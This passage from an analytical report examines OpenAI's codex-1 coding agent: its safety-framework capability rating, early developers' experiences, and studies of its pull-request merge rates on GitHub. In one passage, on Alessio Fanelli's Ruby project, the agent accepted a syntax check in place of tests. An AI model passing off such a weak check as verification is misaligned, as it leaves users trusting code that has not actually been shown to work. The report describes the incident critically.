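- **AI self-improvement:** its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

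OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, determined that codex-1 did not reach High in any of the three areas. OpenAI reported no separate tests of codex-1 in these areas. It argued that the extra training focused on coding style and safety and did not substantially change the model's capabilities. As evidence, it cited that codex-1 performed similarly, on SWE-bench for example, to the version of o3 announced in December 2024.

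The framework permits this shortcut because a fine-tuned version of a model below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. The rating therefore rested on the tests of o3 in the April 2025 system card. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking exercises when given 12 attempts at each, but could not break through either of two simulated networks without partial solution code. In biology, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

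How far those results carry over to codex-1 depends on the category. Training in fixing software probably taught it little about growing viruses. It could plausibly have made the model better at hacking or AI research, which are largely programming, and OpenAI warned in the April card that further fine-tuning might bring out abilities its tests had missed. SWE-bench is relevant to the AI research category but is a poor guide to hacking ability. OpenAI did mention hacking tests for GPT-5-Codex. The model improved significantly on them but stayed below High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes a later model in the line with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability.

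On the day OpenAI called codex-1's abilities similar to o3's, its launch post advertised codex-1 as better than o3, with "cleaner patches" and a higher benchmark score. The two statements do not conflict, because they refer to different versions of o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported OpenAI's confirmation that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model from the one shown in December. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* gave the December version's score on SWE-bench Verified as 71.7%. That is almost the same as codex-1's score, while the lower o3 score in the launch chart is consistent with the April release. Codex-1 could also write cleaner code without any change in its abilities in the three categories.

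OpenAI's argument has a gap because the danger tests in the system card covered the April o3, while the addendum claimed that codex-1 was similar to the December version. The April model is the more useful comparison, and codex-1 beat it by a few points on SWE-bench Verified and on OpenAI's internal tasks. Gains of that size hardly amount to a significant increase in dangerous ability, so the rating was probably right. But the addendum gives no codex-1 score on a more direct test that OpenAI already had. In April, o3 reproduced 44% of a set of real pull requests by OpenAI staff, which is very close to the work codex-1 was trained to do.

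## How developers judged the agent's work

Early users of Codex mostly liked the model and being able to run many small tasks at once. They complained mostly about the rest of the product: long waits, environments that didn't work, packages the agent couldn't install partway through a task, and the $200 monthly price. Researchers later counted how many of the agent's pull requests were merged, out of thousands, but a high merge rate is easy to misinterpret.

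### Testers with early access

Some of the warmest reports came from people OpenAI had given early access. One was johnjwang, whose team at the company Assembled took part in the alpha test. In *A Research Preview of Codex* (2025), the launch-day thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, he wrote that the team could start dozens of small edits at once, such as new tests or refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). He compared the agent to an unlimited supply of junior engineers whose work still needed a lot of attention before release.

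The code itself impressed him less. His team compared it with code from Cursor, an AI code editor, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found the naming, style and logic hard to tell apart. This is mildly disappointing because OpenAI had trained codex-1 for style in particular, though one team's impression is not a controlled test.

Another user, woah, said that people spend most of their time describing tasks and correcting results, and asked what they gained by running the fastest part of the job in parallel. johnjwang answered that an agent takes minutes to finish a task, long enough for an engineer to lose focus, so it makes sense to start another. Starting another task makes use of the waiting time, but it also gives the user more work to review.

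Every, a newsletter and software company, published its review, *Vibe Check* (2025), on launch day after a few days of early access. Its chief executive used Codex to make a small interface change to Cora, the company's email assistant. The change reached customers in less than an hour, although he had never contributed to Cora's code before. Kieran Klaassen, who wrote most of that code, expected to use Codex every day. The chief executive did not, because he usually starts new projects and Codex suited existing ones better.

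A Hacker News user called avital, who worked at OpenAI but not on Codex, once merged seven small-to-medium pull requests before lunch. He would run the same prompt several times, compare the results, rewrite the prompt and repeat. If a task still failed after a few rounds, he gave up on it.

Customer quotes in OpenAI's own posts deserve less weight. In September 2025 OpenAI quoted Tres Wong-Godfrey, a tech lead at Cisco Meraki, who had Codex refactor and write tests for code that another team owned. Embiricos told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had considered a quote for the launch post from a customer who wanted to call Codex a power tool for product managers. Embiricos believed the company had left that line out because it was aiming at professional engineers.

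Embiricos said many of the alpha testers did not find Codex very useful. The team found that OpenAI's own staff started many tasks, sometimes the same one several times, and kept whatever succeeded. OpenAI then changed its introduction to push new users to run tasks in parallel. Embiricos saw running 20 tasks in a day, or even in an hour, as a sign that someone had understood the tool.

His explanation is plausible, since one failed attempt matters little when nine others are running. If he is right, users who delegated one task and waited for it were often disappointed. OpenAI's staff may also have had other advantages over the testers, such as colleagues who could fix a broken environment, and Embiricos gave no figures to separate the effect of those advantages from the effect of different habits.

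### What other users ran into

In *OpenAI Codex hands-on review* (2025), a Hacker News thread from four days after the launch, a user called rmonvfer said he had upgraded from Plus to Pro just to try Codex but soon planned to downgrade. He complained that he had to wait for an unknown length of time and define an environment before the agent was any use. He also missed o3's ability to search the web, which he considered one of its main strengths in ChatGPT.

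Others in the thread had trouble with setup. alexjplant was building an application for Amazon's cloud and tested it with LocalStack, a program that imitates Amazon's services and has to run in a container. As far as he could tell, Codex did not allow containers inside its own container, so he could not run LocalStack there. IanCal had two versions of one repository, and Codex worked with only one of them. But when he asked it to add an endpoint (an address where a server accepts requests), it produced the code, the database changes and the tests, and the result seemed fine to him.

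The thread discussed a review by the developer Zachary Proser, also called *OpenAI Codex Hands-on Review*. After about three days, Proser estimated a 40–60% chance that he would be happy enough with a result to open a pull request. Codex did well on small chores such as changing wording or style. It could not install newer versions of packages, so he still had to fix outdated dependencies himself. Sometimes a task would not start or a pull request would not open, without explanation. He saw no marked improvement in the model, but he also thought it was a descendant of GPT-3, so his judgment of the model is less reliable than his account of the failures.

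Experiences with larger jobs varied. Proser found big refactoring jobs cumbersome because Codex opened a new pull request for every round of changes. The developer Flavio Adamo reported that Codex took 12 minutes to move an old project from Python 2.7 to 3.11 and to a much newer version of the web framework Django. He then spent a few more minutes fixing problems with the project's containers.

Developers also disagreed about the price. Fleischman Mena calculated that Pro cost $2,160 a year more than Plus and doubted it was worth it. The sum was small for a professional programmer if Codex saved even a couple of hours a month, but it was a lot for a hobbyist to pay for a research preview.

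The most worrying failure came on a Ruby project belonging to Alessio Fanelli, the Latent Space host, where the agent accepted a syntax check in place of tests. A syntax check shows only that Ruby can read the file, not that the program works. A fix for the astropy bug could pass the equivalent check in Python and still return the wrong matrix. Fanelli suspected that an AGENTS.md file would have helped.

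OpenAI's Embiricos gave similar advice, recommending modular code and languages with declared data types. He described an engineer who built a new system quickly with tools like Codex. When the team moved that system into ChatGPT's large, fast-grown codebase, the engineer's commit rate plummeted, even though the tools had kept improving. Results therefore depended heavily on the project, which also matters when interpreting the merge rates.

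### What OpenAI had fixed by September 2025

By mid-September OpenAI had addressed most of these complaints. Since June, the Plus plan had eased complaints about price, and optional internet access had eased those about missing packages. Automatic setup now saved users some of the work of defining an environment. Codex could also open a browser, which Every had noted was missing at launch, to look at a page it had built and attach a screenshot. OpenAI did not mention support for running containers inside Codex's container, which alexjplant needed, in its announcement.

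The improvement in waiting times is harder to assess. OpenAI reported a 90% cut in median completion time from reusing prepared containers, which saves setup time but does not speed up the model. If taken literally, the figure means that setup had taken up about nine-tenths of the time for a typical task. That would support IanCal's view that the steps around the model caused more of the slowness than the model itself. But OpenAI gave no times in minutes, and the 90% may instead describe the wait before the agent started work.

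### Counting the agent's pull requests

The main record of what projects did with Codex's work is AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) published the first version, which ran to 22 June 2025. It contains 456,535 pull requests, of which Codex opened 411,621 in little more than five weeks. A later paper, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), describes a larger version that includes a curated set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). Codex opened 21,799 of the pull requests in the curated set.

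The curated entries stop on 30 July 2025, before any reported change of model, so the cloud agent's work in them dates from the codex-1 period. It is less certain that all the Codex entries came from the cloud agent. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for pull requests from branches whose names begin with `codex/`, starting on 16 May 2025. They adapted the method from PRarena, a public tracker of coding agents that Willison (2025) described in *aavetis/PRarena* as updating every three hours.

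The search matches branch names, so it can't confirm which program wrote the code. It would include a Codex CLI user's pull request if the branch name began the same way, and miss cloud work that a user copied to a local machine and submitted under another branch name. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes the dataset's Codex as a tool that developers call from terminals, code editors or their own programs. But the search starts on the cloud agent's release date, a month after Codex CLI came out, and the surge in pull requests fits that launch. Most entries are probably codex-1's work, with an unknown share from Codex CLI.

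### Why the merge rates differ

Studies of this dataset report quite different merge rates. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used nearly all the curated pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used only those that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) used only those from more popular projects and excluded any that only bots had reviewed.

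| Study | Codex pull requests | Minimum stars | Open ones counted? | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 2,686 | 500 | yes | 65.3% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 3,989 | 500 | no | 71.0% |
| Pinna and colleagues | 2,002 | 100 | no | 77.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 21,787 | 100 | yes | 83% |

The 83% is an unweighted average over ten kinds of task, so 207 performance improvements count as much as 10,019 new features. Weighting each kind by its number of pull requests also gives about 83%.

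The filter on outside comments matters more, because it removes changes that a developer merged without discussion. The effect is largest for pull requests that add or change tests. Rahman and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of them, while Pinna and colleagues found 59.6%. For bug fixes the two rates are nearly equal, at 82% and 83.0%. Pinna and colleagues also required a permissive licence, which could explain some of the difference.

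The two lowest rates come from the projects with more stars, which may be stricter. Li and colleagues' figure is also low because it counts undecided cases as unmerged. Projects had rejected 21.3% of the Codex pull requests in their sample, which leaves 13.4% still open. Among those with a decision, the merge rate was

```
65.3 / (65.3 + 21.3) ≈ 0.754, or about 75%
```

In the same study, popular projects merged 76.8% of human pull requests, 11.5 points more than for Codex. Among pull requests that had been either accepted or rejected, the gap narrows to about 7 points (83% against 75%). Codex did worse even though documentation, which projects accept readily, made up 21.3% of its pull requests and 7.8% of the human ones. Projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of people's. But the human pull requests came from a wider set of projects, so differences between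 projects could explain part of the gap.

### What a high merge rate leaves out

Codex's merge rate was higher than its main rivals'. In the sample from popular projects, developers merged 48.9% of pull requests from Devin, Cognition's agent, and 38.2% of those from GitHub Copilot's agent. The agents opened pull requests at different stages, though. Copilot's agent opened one when it started a job, and half of its jobs took more than 12.8 minutes to finish. Codex users saw the finished diff before deciding whether to open a pull request.

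Luke Hoban, who worked on coding agents at GitHub, a competitor, wrote in the Hacker News thread *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance* that Codex's rate would look good even if users were abandoning many of its changes in private. A user called frognumber, replying to HiPHInch's post of the same tracker, said he did abandon changes this way and never opened a pull request for nonsense. He had once opened one where Codex edited all the right places but made the wrong changes, which he then corrected by hand.

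Proser's estimate shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a user opens a pull request for half of Codex's results, the middle of his range, and projects merge 78% of those. Then

```
0.50 × 0.78 = 0.39
```

so only 39% of the original tasks end in merged code. A rival that opened a pull request for every task and had 45% of them merged would have completed more of the work while appearing far less reliable. The 50% is one reviewer's guess from his first three days, so the result is an illustration and not an estimate of codex-1's true success rate.

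A merge may also involve little outside scrutiny. Li and colleagues found that half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for people's. Peralta and colleagues read 167 merged Codex pull requests and found no visible round of feedback or correction in 165. Rahman and colleagues reported that 98.2% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments. That figure apparently excludes some kinds of feedback, because Pinna and colleagues' sample includes 2,002 Codex pull requests with an outside review or comment, which is 9% of Codex's total.

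A developer who merged a pull request quickly may have already read the diff and the test log in ChatGPT before opening it. GitHub would have no record of that reading, so its data can't be used to distinguish this developer from one who read nothing.

Rejections are also hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues examined 113 rejected Codex pull requests. Of these, 54 had clearly failed, for example by breaking tests, 19 were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 40 had no visible reason for rejection.

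The few direct checks on the quality of Codex's work are less favorable than its merge rate. Rahman and colleagues used a trained classifier to find commit messages that explain both what changed and why. Averaged across task types, 32% of Codex's messages passed, the lowest share of the five agents. OpenAI had trained codex-1 to write short pull request descriptions, which may have made its commit messages shorter too. A poor message makes a change harder to understand later, but the code may still be sound.

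### How much depended on the project

Task types explain only part of Codex's lead. Across all five agents, Pinna and colleagues found merge rates of 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for new features, so an agent can have a higher overall rate because it did more of the easier tasks. But Codex also had the highest merge rate on bug fixes, at 83.0%, compared with 80.4% for Cursor and 45.6% for Devin. Anthropic's Claude Code had higher merge rates than Codex on new features and documentation, but on a much smaller sample.

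Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects. About two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed lay between projects, even after he allowed for the size and type of change, the agent, and the project's popularity, language, size and age.

Projects also differed more in how they treated agents than in how they treated people. Across 280 projects that received work from both, the variance between projects in waiting time was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people, and the variance in rejection was 2.39 times as large. These figures do not show whether agents did better or worse than people on average.

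Codex's merge rate is hard to compare with those of other agents, mainly because 285 of the 392 projects in Russo's analysis received pull requests from only one agent. If Codex's users happened to work in projects that merge pull requests readily, its rate would be high whatever the quality of its code. A fair comparison needs projects that received pull requests from more than one agent, and only 107 of the 392 did.

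Many users may have approved their own work. Owners or members of a project started 43.8% of the agents' pull requests, but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones. Agents' pull requests were also about three times as likely to be merged within two minutes without a recorded review or comment (9.6% against 2.9%). The agent figures combine all five agents. Russo's data do not identify who merged each change, so the share of self-approved Codex work is unknown. Self-approval is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the developer's role explained only about a tenth of the variation in how often projects rejected agents' work.

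AIDev also has no separate record of o3 doing the same work, so it cannot show whether codex-1's extra training made code easier to merge. Russo suggests that teams choosing an agent try it in their own project and compare its pull requests with those from their human developers. He expects the waiting times in such a trial to predict later rework and reverted changes better than benchmark scores do, but he has not yet tested this.
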